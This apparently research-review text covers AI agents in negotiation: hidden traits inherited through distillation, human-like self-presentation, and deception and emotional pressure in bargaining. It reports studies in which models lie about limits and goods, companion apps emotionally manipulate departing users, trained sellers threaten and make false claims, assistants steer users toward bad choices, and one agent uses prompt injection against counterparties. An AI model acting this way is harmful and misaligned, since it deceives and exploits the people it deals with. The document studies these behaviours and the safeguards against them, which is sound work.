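A developer can reduce the risk of hidden traits by choosing a teacher from another model family. Several of the negotiation students described earlier had such a teacher, including the Mistral models that learned from GPT-4. But when Mistral learned from its own best conversations, teacher and student were closely related. Choosing a different family also doesn't protect against visible habits. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between families through ordinary written answers, even after an LLM judge had removed every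 answer that seemed to hint at it. Later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining text.

Switching teachers can also make the intended training less effective. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) trained models to treat threats against a harmless stand-in like real threats. Fine-tuning a model on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on another model's.

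To find out what the teacher has passed on, the developer can train a control student on examples from a version of the teacher without the strategy, keeping the starting model, settings, prompts and number of examples the same. For the bicycle buyer, these examples would be ordinary negotiations over the same bicycles. Comparing the student only with the starting model would mix the effects of the strategy with those of fine-tuning in general. To test whether the strategy can also pass through unrelated data, the developer can train another pair of students on the two teachers' answers to unrelated questions, then compare how they haggle.

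Tests should also go beyond the trained task:

- **Other roles.** A student trained to ask for money should also be tested when it holds the money.
- **Related traits.** *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found in all 30 of its conditions that traits similar to the teacher's rose along with it. After training for firmness, a developer might check for hostility too.
- **The instructions used in deployment.** One of Nief and colleagues' students named wolves 98% of the time under the system prompt from its training, but only 13% of the time with an empty one.
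- **Indirect questions.** Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories.

Rare misconduct requires many tests. If none of 300 independent answers is harmful, the true rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence.

If the tests reveal broad misalignment, more training may help. In the OpenAI experiments, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Penalties that keep the student close to its original model are riskier. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a penalty stopped misaligned conduct from spreading to other subjects, but in their own experiments, such penalties strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences.

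## How human-like self-presentation affects users

In this section, human-likeness means how human an agent seems to its users, most of whom know that it is a program. A program that sells bicycles might converse competently by answering quickly, remembering that the buyer needs a basket, and keeping to the subject. Another might invent a body, a past and feelings for itself by writing that it rode this bicycle along the river every summer and would hate to see it go.

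An agent that converses well can seem human without claiming human characteristics. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, which they knew was a chatbot. Almost 68% found it somewhat or completely humanlike. When the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their perspective, and 23% mentioned its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. But the chatbot had instructions not to claim human characteristics, so participants had few such claims to notice.

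### Fourteen cues

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, which tests for 14 behaviours that may lead users to see an agent as human. The last column shows what a bicycle-selling agent might write.

| Category | Behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personhood | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns | "My brother taught me to ride on one of these." |
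| Internal states | Desires, emotions, agency | "I'd be sad to see it go." |
| Physical embodiment | Having a body, moving, sensing | "I took it out this morning and the brakes felt sharp." |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation, relatability, references to a friendship or romance | "Moving house is exhausting, so no wonder you're stressed." |

The researchers wrote 120 opening messages to draw out these behaviours, such as a question about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity. They adapted each one to eight scenarios, including planning a trip and coping with burnout. Gemini 1.5 Pro then played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four 2024 models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Three LLM judges labelled the replies, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of them found it. For pronouns, the researchers used a word count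 instead.

The four models behaved similarly. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's messages. The 14 behaviours were most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of them, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five, so a single-turn test would miss those appearances.

This doesn't show that models become more human-like as they talk. A behaviour with a steady 10% chance of appearing in each reply would also first appear after turn one in about 76% of the conversations that contained it. A human-like reply was more likely right after another one, which is better evidence of a build-up, but even that may only mean that some topics prompt these behaviours throughout a conversation.

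To find out whether the behaviours affect real users, the researchers randomly assigned 1,101 people to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show many of the behaviours and the other prompted to show few. After talking to it for 10 to 20 minutes, people rated the high-frequency version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, and the low-frequency version 3.25. They also described the high-frequency version in words that better suited a person. The prompts changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one behaviour, such as inventing a childhood, from that of another, such as saying something kind.

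### Comparing "she said" with "it said"

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, devised a score called HumT that needs no judges and can cover hundreds of thousands of texts. It measures how human the tone of a text is, in four steps:

1. Take the first 300 characters of the text.
2. Make three versions of it, which begin with "He said", "She said" and "It said".
3. Have GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, calculate the probability of each version.
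4. Add the probabilities for "he" and "she", divide by the probability for "it", and take the natural logarithm.

HumT(*s*) = ln( [*P*(He said *s*) + *P*(She said *s*)] / *P*(It said *s*) )

Suppose the text is "Sorry, I can't go below $85", and the three versions have probabilities of 3, 3 and 1 in a trillion. The ratio is (3 + 3)/1 = 6, so the score is ln 6, or about 1.79. A list of frame sizes and gears might have probabilities of 1, 1 and 4 in a trillion, which gives a ratio of 0.5 and a score of −0.69. A text that is equally probable in all three versions scores ln 2 rather than zero, so HumT is more useful for comparing texts than for classifying a single one.

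Four students who knew the project labelled texts as human-like or not, and the texts they labelled human-like had higher HumT scores on average. High-scoring texts contain more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language. HumT therefore measures tone rather than honesty. "I can help with that" and "I grew up by the sea" could score about the same, although the second falsely claims a human past.

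HumT also correlated strongly (0.87) with a score for social closeness, which compares openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". GPT-2 produced both scores by the same method, which may have inflated the correlation. Cheng and colleagues link closeness to overreliance and emotional dependence but did not measure either.

### What users prefer

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples of preferences and everyday use. In all five preference datasets, the answers people chose had a less human-like tone on average than the ones they rejected, though the differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, a collection with many conversations about values and controversial subjects, where the ratio behind the score was about 4% lower for the preferred answers. For greetings, the preferred answers were instead about 3% more human-like, but this difference was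 not statistically significant.

People may have chosen answers for being useful or truthful rather than for their tone. In one pair, the rejected answer cheerfully offers to help with some code, while the preferred one explains how to do it. In another, the rejected answer gives the model's age as 30, while the preferred one says the model is an AI.

The researchers also trained a model to sound less human, using a method they call DumT. They selected 500 pairs of answers in which the preferred one also had the lower HumT score, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO, which Hasan and colleagues used for the opposite purpose. This lowered the model's HumT scores without reducing its overall performance on a standard benchmark. Annotators then compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the tone clearly differed. They preferred the DumT answer in 40% of cases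 and the original in 36%, not a significant difference. Those who preferred DumT found it more concise, or disliked a machine claiming to be sorry. Others liked the original's friendliness. A developer can apparently remove much of the human-like tone without making users much less satisfied, but the study doesn't show that users would be happier.

When asked directly in the ten-country study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more human-like than the one they had just used. This is compatible with the HumT results. The participants had chatted about everyday subjects such as food, whereas many of the preference datasets compare single answers to requests for information. The participants also judged human-likeness largely by flow and understanding, which an agent can have without claiming to feel happy for the user.

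### Engagement without trust

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then tested how human-like design affected 2,400 people in six countries, all of whom knew they were talking to an AI. The most human-like version of GPT-4o had a name, an informal style, varying response times, and instructions to be warm and build a relationship. The least human-like version was neutral and factual. People wrote more to the most human-like version, but in a game with real payoffs they entrusted both with almost exactly the same number of points. Brazilians reported more trust in the most human-like version, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one that had the human-like style without the warmth. With about 100 people per version in each country, these national differences are only suggestive.

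Warmth can make an agent less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had 407 people decide on a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. After reading experts' advice, participants talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued against it. Adding greetings, praise and emojis reduced the assistant's effect on participants' confidence in the experts. Tailoring its explanations to their job or hobbies also reduced this effect, but combining the two restored much of it. Neither detectably changed participants' decisions. In every version, including the one with neither feature, most of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

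Warmth may also make a model's advice worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that five models trained to be warmer had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. Users who trust a warm model as much as a neutral one would then trust it too much.

### Four weeks of conversation

Short experiments can miss attachment, which takes time to develop. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A steering vector set how relationship-seeking the model's replies were, from cold and formal at −1 to very warm at +1. The warmer versions simulated emotions, claimed lived experience and disclosed more about themselves over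 time.

Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the difference shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Reliance and willingness to share personal information were each 2 to 3 points higher. Relationship-seeking had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

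Preference data collected after one conversation would overstate how much people will enjoy a warm agent later, and wouldn't show their growing attachment. More warmth did not always increase the effects. Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3.

Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they grew sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. That label seems too strong. Overall, 68% of participants grew sadder and 41% liked the AI less, so about 28% would fit the description even if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person in every 23 fit the description after using a relationship-seeking version than after using a relationship-avoiding one.

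*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes stronger dependence among users of AI companions, including one who felt sad about venting to an AI because they had no one else. Such accounts can't show whether the companions made people lonelier or lonely people sought them out.

### Replies to a goodbye

Many users of companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which gives the app a chance to keep them talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six such apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked whether each final reply was emotionally manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.ai and 14% for Chai, an average of 37% across the five.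 Flourish, a wellness app, had none, which lowers the average for all six to 31%.

In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies, or a plainer control message, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

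| Companion's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
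| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. People responded to the hint out of curiosity and to the other replies out of anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, as they might to a person.

The most effective reply, the hint, didn't claim feelings or a body, and it didn't make people more likely to want to quit. The plea and the grabbed arm, which depend on such claims, put people off the most. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore miss the tactic that keeps users longest. But the experiment probably exaggerates how well the hint keeps people who want to leave. The software told people when to say goodbye, so many may have been in no hurry to go, and asking "What is it?" is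 a normal response to a hint.

### Grading and disclosing

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, propose four levels based on what a system claims about itself:

- **Level 0:** it claims nothing human, like a delivery robot that doesn't speak.
- **Level 1:** it has human-like features but makes clear that it is a machine.
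- **Level 2:** it speaks as "I" and implies goals of its own, without correcting users who take this literally.
- **Level 3:** it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

Under the proposed framework, Level 1 would be the norm for most uses. Level 2 would need a strong reason, such as helping a child learn, and Level 3 would be acceptable only in rare cases, such as preventing a suicide. The framework is preliminary, and some agents don't fit neatly into it. For example, a companion that writes "I'm an AI, and I'll miss you" says it is a machine, as Level 1 requires, but also claims an emotion, as in Level 3.

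That message would also satisfy a rule that covers only identity. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using an undisclosed bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and it could apply to an online bicycle seller. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours.

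### What a label changes

An AI label does little when people already know they are talking to an AI. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a GPT-5.6 chatbot that tried to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information.

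Another group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Knowing the chatbot's purpose evidently made people harder to persuade, though we can't tell from the experiment which part of the disclosure mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a notice's reliability depends on the company that writes it.

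Warnings about behaviour have been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but they remained just as convinced that they were right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. They also felt just as understood and cared for, which may be why the warning failed.

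Neither experiment tested people who would otherwise have thought the agent was human, and a label could matter much more for them. Judges in typed tests have often mistaken models for people, and in the group bargaining experiment described earlier, players gave less to opponents labelled as AI. A bicycle buyer who learns that the seller is a program may stop believing its stories about summers by the river. But a buyer who already knew might benefit more from learning that the program has instructions to get the highest price it can.

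## Deception, pressure and emotional appeals in bargaining

An agent told to get the highest price can argue for it honestly, or it can bluff, plead and flatter as people do. In this section, human-likeness means matching how people behave, particularly how they use deception and emotional influence. Few of the experiments measured how often people deceive in the same task, so most can't show whether agents are more or less honest than people.

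### What negotiators accept from each other

| Tactic | What it involves | Example from the bicycle sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | Giving a false impression of what one will accept or do | "I can't go above $75," from a buyer who would pay $100 |
| Lying about facts | Making a false statement about the goods or the circumstances | "The brakes are new," when they are ten years old |
| Misrepresenting preferences | Pretending to want something in order to trade it away | Demanding a helmet, then giving it up for a lower price |
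| Emotional pressure | Using pity, guilt, fear or urgency to win a concession | "I'll lose my job if I can't cycle to work." |
| Flattery | Praising the other side insincerely to make them agreeable | "You're the only honest seller on this site." |

Professional rules distinguish between bluffing and lying. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to make false statements of material fact to other people, but its comment says that a party's estimate of a price, or of what settlement it would accept, ordinarily doesn't count as one. The rule therefore ordinarily allows a bluff about the buyer's limit but not a lie about the brakes. Pretending to want the helmet is usually acceptable for the same reason, since it concerns the negotiator's own wishes. An invented rival buyer is closer to a lie about facts, although negotiators often call it a bluff. Praise and pleading are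 ordinary parts of haggling, but most people would object to frightening a vulnerable person into a sale.

Albert Carr's 1968 essay in the *Harvard Business Review*, the best-known defence of bluffing, compared business to poker. Poker players don't feel cheated by a bluff, because everyone knows the rules and can bluff too. The comparison fails if one side doesn't know it is playing, or can't play nearly as well.

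In one view, agents should be free to do whatever their users could properly do themselves. A buyer whose agent must admit it would pay up to $100 will probably pay close to $100, while a human seller can still bluff. The agent could honestly decline to name its limit, but a skilled seller may take that as a sign of a high limit.

The opposite view is that the limits on human bluffing disappear at scale. A person can haggle with only a few people at a time, may feel ashamed of bluffing, and may meet the same seller again. A company's agent can bluff to a million customers, learn which wording works best and adapt it to each of them. Bluffs can also destroy deals. If the bicycle buyer insists on a limit of $70 and the seller on a minimum of $90, and neither backs down, they lose a surplus of $40. But a developer who finds a dishonest habit in an agent can correct it in every copy, which nobody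 can do with human salespeople.

The poker comparison is most convincing when two companies' agents bargain under rules both companies have accepted, and least convincing when a shopper is messaging a retailer's agent. Neither view justifies lies about the goods.

### Begging, insults and hard bargaining

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a set of three bargaining games for language models. In the first, the players trade resources. In the second, a seller whose item cost 40 units of a fictional currency bargains with a buyer who would pay up to 60. The third is a version of the ultimatum game, in which one player has $100, the two make offers to split it, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

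To test social tactics, the researchers had two copies of GPT-4 play against each other. The first copy had ordinary instructions. The second either had ordinary instructions, was told to fake desperation and beg, or was told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times. Faking desperation raised the second copy's payoff by as much as 20%.

Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, the cunning player got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, while the ordinary second player almost never did. Yet both averaged about $49, because the cunning player's talks more often ended with both sides getting nothing. For example, a player who gets $70 of $100 in 70% of games and nothing in the rest also averages $49, while the opponent averages only $21. Insults can therefore greatly reduce the opponent's earnings without increasing the insulter's.

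GPT-4's bargaining habits made it easy to exploit. It tended to split the difference between the last two offers, so the other side could move the price in its favor by making an extreme demand. When the researchers gave the buyer a limit about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer's first counter-offer was higher than the seller's asking price in 41% of trials.

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,737 rounds of a nearly identical buying and selling game between six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model played one of seven personas. The seller won if the price was above 50, and the buyer if it was below.

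| Persona | Win rate as seller | Average price as seller | Win rate as buyer | Average price as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 65% | 56.0 | 63% | 46.4 |
| Cunning | 64% | 55.1 | 62% | 47.0 |
| Selfish | 51% | 51.6 | 55% | 49.0 |
| Desperate | 44% | 47.5 | 61% | 46.7 |
| None | 33% | 47.5 | 48% | 51.0 |
| Cooperative | 16% | 43.9 | 42% | 52.4 |
| Altruistic | 15% | 43.6 | 44% | 52.3 |

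The cunning persona, which was meant to mislead, did about as well as the competitive one, which was only meant to push hard, so the gains may have come from toughness rather than deceit. Desperation saved buyers about 4 units but didn't raise sellers' average price.

The scoring favored risk-takers because it counted failed talks as draws and treated every draw as a price of 50 in the averages. A seller who got no deal therefore appears to have done better than one who sold for 45 and made a profit of 5. This probably had little effect on the results, since only 5.5% of rounds were draws, but it would matter in a market where more talks fail.

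### Warm agents reach more deals

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues organised a negotiation competition at MIT, which they describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then negotiated 180,098 times over furniture prices, a rental contract and a job contract, and failed talks counted in full. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and understanding the other side's needs) and for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests).

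Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points, got better results in price haggling and left their counterparties more satisfied. They succeeded because they reached more deals. Among completed deals alone, warmer agents earned fewer points and more dominant agents earned more.

Suppose two sellers would each accept as little as $60 for the bicycle. The tough one gets $90 but completes only 45% of sales, while the warm one gets $75 and completes 95%. The tough seller gains $30 per completed sale and would win every completed deal by the standard of Jeon and colleagues. The warm seller gains only $15 per completed sale but earns more on average across all attempts, $14.25 compared with $13.50.

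This explains part of the disagreement between the two experiments. Few talks failed in the buying and selling game, so toughness did little harm there. The competition also included contracts with several issues, where asking questions helps the two sides find useful swaps. And the altruistic persona was supposed to sacrifice its own gains, whereas an agent can be warm without doing so.

Entrants wrote their own instructions, so warmth was not randomly assigned, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. The satisfaction ratings came from the agents themselves. In a separate check, agents' ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings.

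### How much lying helps

An agent's warmth or toughness doesn't show whether it is lying. *PieArena* comes closer to measuring how much lying helps. LLM judges found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11% for Grok 4. Agents that lied more than their counterparties tended to get a modestly larger share of the surplus. Always lying to a counterparty that never lied would be associated with a share about 3 percentage points larger than if both sides lied equally often. This is only an association, and Grok 4 got competitive results despite lying much less than the others.

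More deception doesn't necessarily bring more success. In the bidding experiments of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents usually deceived even when their instructions didn't mention deception. Giving GPT-5 permission to deceive raised its deception density score from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve its win rate.

Permission to lie had a similar effect in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), in which agents in a sustainability game announced their next moves. The share of announcements that turned out to be false rose from 44% without permission to 65% with it. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. These figures may overstate deliberate lying, because an agent that honestly changed its plan would count as a liar. CICERO, the Diplomacy agent, also misled allies by changing its plans.

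Circumstances also affect whether a model deceives. *DecepEval* (2026) has 1,532 professional tasks, each with a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions made nine frontier models more deceptive, including those that had rarely deceived in the neutral versions. An agent that is honest in neutral tests may therefore become deceptive when it has a sales target to meet.

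Asking the model how it would behave is an even weaker test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a short hypothetical question is very different from the long stream of messages, documents and tools an agent works with.

### Training to win customers

El and Zou tested whether competition for customers makes models less honest. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B write competing sales pitches from descriptions of Amazon products. Simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with 20 different personas, chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained each model on the majority's choices. A second version of the training also taught the models to predict the customers' comments. Similar experiments covered election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o then flagged messages that misrepresented the facts.

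These are the results for the second version. The win rate is against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
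| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou's best-known figures for sales, mentioned earlier, come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is also a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%. If each of the 1,024 test products had one pitch, about 27 pitches were misleading instead of 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qwen's rise on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance. An increase appeared in 18 of the 20 comparisons, which include measures of populism and harmful encouragement, so the overall pattern is better evidence than the sales result.

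The false claims can't explain most of Llama's success. Its win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misleading pitches became only 0.3 points more common. Real people also preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. A developer could probably keep most of this gain while removing misleading pitches, such as one with a made-up claim that a watch case was silicone.

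Training agents against each other doesn't necessarily make them fair. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer and a seller together, the two became aggressive instead of settling on a cooperative midpoint. The outcomes favoured the seller, and the total gain was lower than for the untrained agents. In *EvoEmo* (2025), sellers optimised for their own payoff learned to threaten price rises after a few rounds and to make false claims about the product's condition or the demand for it.

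In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) instructed assistants running on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to steer simulated users toward bad decisions in eight situations, and let them choose how. The assistants used flattery, anxiety and reassurance. When one user was thinking of reporting misconduct at work, an assistant praised the integrity of the user's father, then described a ruined career, and finally presented silence as a way to protect the user's job and the dog's food supply.

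Open contradiction often failed, but planning made the assistants subtler and more successful. When the assistants planned, the simulated users accepted the bad advice in 15% of cases without an extra exchange and in 36% with one. These users were language models, so the percentages may not apply to people. The experiment also can't show how often an assistant would manipulate users without being told to.

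### When both sides are agents

People can lose money when agents bargain for them, even though the agents can't be frightened or flattered the way a person can. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and houses. They compared the deals that DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, made with a copy of itself to the deals it made with weaker models. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as a buyer, and weaker sellers got prices 7–14% lower than it did as a seller.

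A seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage than the price. If the bicycle sells for $64.50 instead of $75, the price is 14% lower, but the seller's gain over the $60 minimum falls by 70%, from $15 to $4.50. Some agents sell at a loss. In Jeon and colleagues' game, Gemini 1.5 Flash won only 5% of its rounds as a seller. Its average price in the rounds it lost works out to less than 39, below its cost of 40.

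OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but it still exceeded its user's budget in 2.7% of negotiations, compared with 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Several weaker models paid more than the list price when their budget allowed it, often after revealing the budget at the seller's request. Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, partly because a buyer with a low limit can only complete cheap deals.

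Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence from a market with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking anyone for approval, and the employees then exchanged the items. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in that market. In two parallel markets, whose deals nobody carried out, each person had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

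For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These are large differences when the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them.

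The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one parallel market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether people can tell the difference. They might not be able to, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle doesn't normally find out that another agent would have got $65.

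Emotional language can also be used to attack the other agent. It can change that agent's offers even if it conveys nothing about the goods, as Long and colleagues found with their debt collectors. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) tested six emotions with five models and found that the buyer's emotion had the most influence on whether the two sides reached a deal. The seller's emotion mainly affected how the bargaining went.

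An agent can recognise an emotional appeal as a tactic and still give in to it. In a dialogue that Jeon and colleagues published, a seller with a cost of 40 begged for a better price. In its private reasoning, the buyer at first dismissed the pleading as a tactic. After the buyer offered 48, the seller claimed to be on its knees and unable to go below 50 without defaulting on its loans. The buyer then took this distress as evidence that 50 really was the seller's limit, and accepted.

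Other attacks would make no sense against a person. One of the most successful agents at bargaining over price in the MIT competition used prompt injection, which is text designed to override a model's instructions, to make counterparties reveal what they would offer. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterparties' satisfaction. Nonsensical proposals can also win concessions. Bianchi and colleagues describe an ultimatum game in which GPT-4 offered an even split and GPT-3.5 proposed in reply to contribute money it didn't have. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but also raised its offer to $70. The researchers warn that someone could make such errors on purpose.

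### Safeguards and what they miss

Developers can remove dishonest messages from training records. A filter can catch "The brakes are new" if the listing contradicts it, but it usually can't check "$75 is my limit", since few records include the buyer's real limit. Filtering also affects only what a model learns by imitation. A model rewarded for good deals can still learn to deceive, as the agent that feigned interest in worthless books did.

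During reinforcement learning, the developer knows the agent's limit and can subtract points for false statements about it. If a lie gains *G* and a detector catches it with probability *d*, a penalty *P* removes the incentive to lie only if:

*d* × *P* > *G*

The detector that Pi and colleagues first used missed 73% of the manipulative assistants. At that rate, a penalty would have to exceed $37 to deter a lie worth $10. When the detector gave a score from 0 to 10, it missed only 20%, which lowers the required penalty to $12.50. But the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best on these conversations, so it may work less well on new ones.

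A larger penalty doesn't help with lies that the detector misses, and training may make those lies more common. It also doesn't help with statements that are misleading but not clearly false, such as a vague claim that a product uses "high-quality materials". Telling a model to be truthful isn't enough, since El and Zou's models had such instructions and still deceived.

Another safeguard is to limit an agent's authority with software instead of relying on its prompt. Bergemann and colleagues keep binding offers separate from message text, so a program can check each offer without interpreting the conversation. For the bicycle, it could block any offer above $100. That would prevent the budget violations in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, but the agent could still pay $99 for a bicycle it could have bought for $65. The owner could reduce this risk by giving the agent a limit of $80 and requiring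 approval for anything higher. This would also keep the agent from revealing the owner's $100 limit. None of these limits would stop the agent from lying to the seller.

Auditors can check an agent's claims against logs of its messages, offers and private limits. They could find, for instance, that an agent with a budget of $100 had told 500 sellers it couldn't go above $75. But one side's log doesn't include the other side's limits, and a single bad deal can look normal. If the owner of the broken bicycle had seen only the log of the $38 sale, they couldn't have learned from it about the $65 one. Auditors therefore need to compare many deals, ideally with different agents selling the same goods.

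Deception can also show in what an agent proposes. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) flags proposals in Diplomacy that are likely to be deceptive, using a component of CICERO that estimates the value of moves. A proposal is suspicious if following it would hurt the recipient and benefit the proposer. The method judges the proposed moves rather than the wording, so polite phrasing doesn't hide a deceptive proposal. But it requires a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to both sides, which is much harder to get for the sale of a used bicycle than for a board game. It also can't detect a seller's lie about the bicycle's brakes, because the offer itself may look reasonable.

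Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. An agent that frightened an indebted pensioner into selling a house cheaply might violate both bans.

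Overcharging one bicycle buyer by $5 would almost certainly not count as significant harm under Article 5. Overcharging a million buyers by the same amount would cost them $5 million. The article mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether regulators could add up such small losses. The ban also concerns people's behaviour, so it may not apply when a seller's agent deceives a buyer's agent, because the buyer loses money without having made the decision. Disclosure rules don't fill this gap, because they reveal that the seller is a machine but not whether its claims are true. Ordinary laws against fraud and misleading sales still apply to the company that uses the agent, but the buyer first has to discover the lie.
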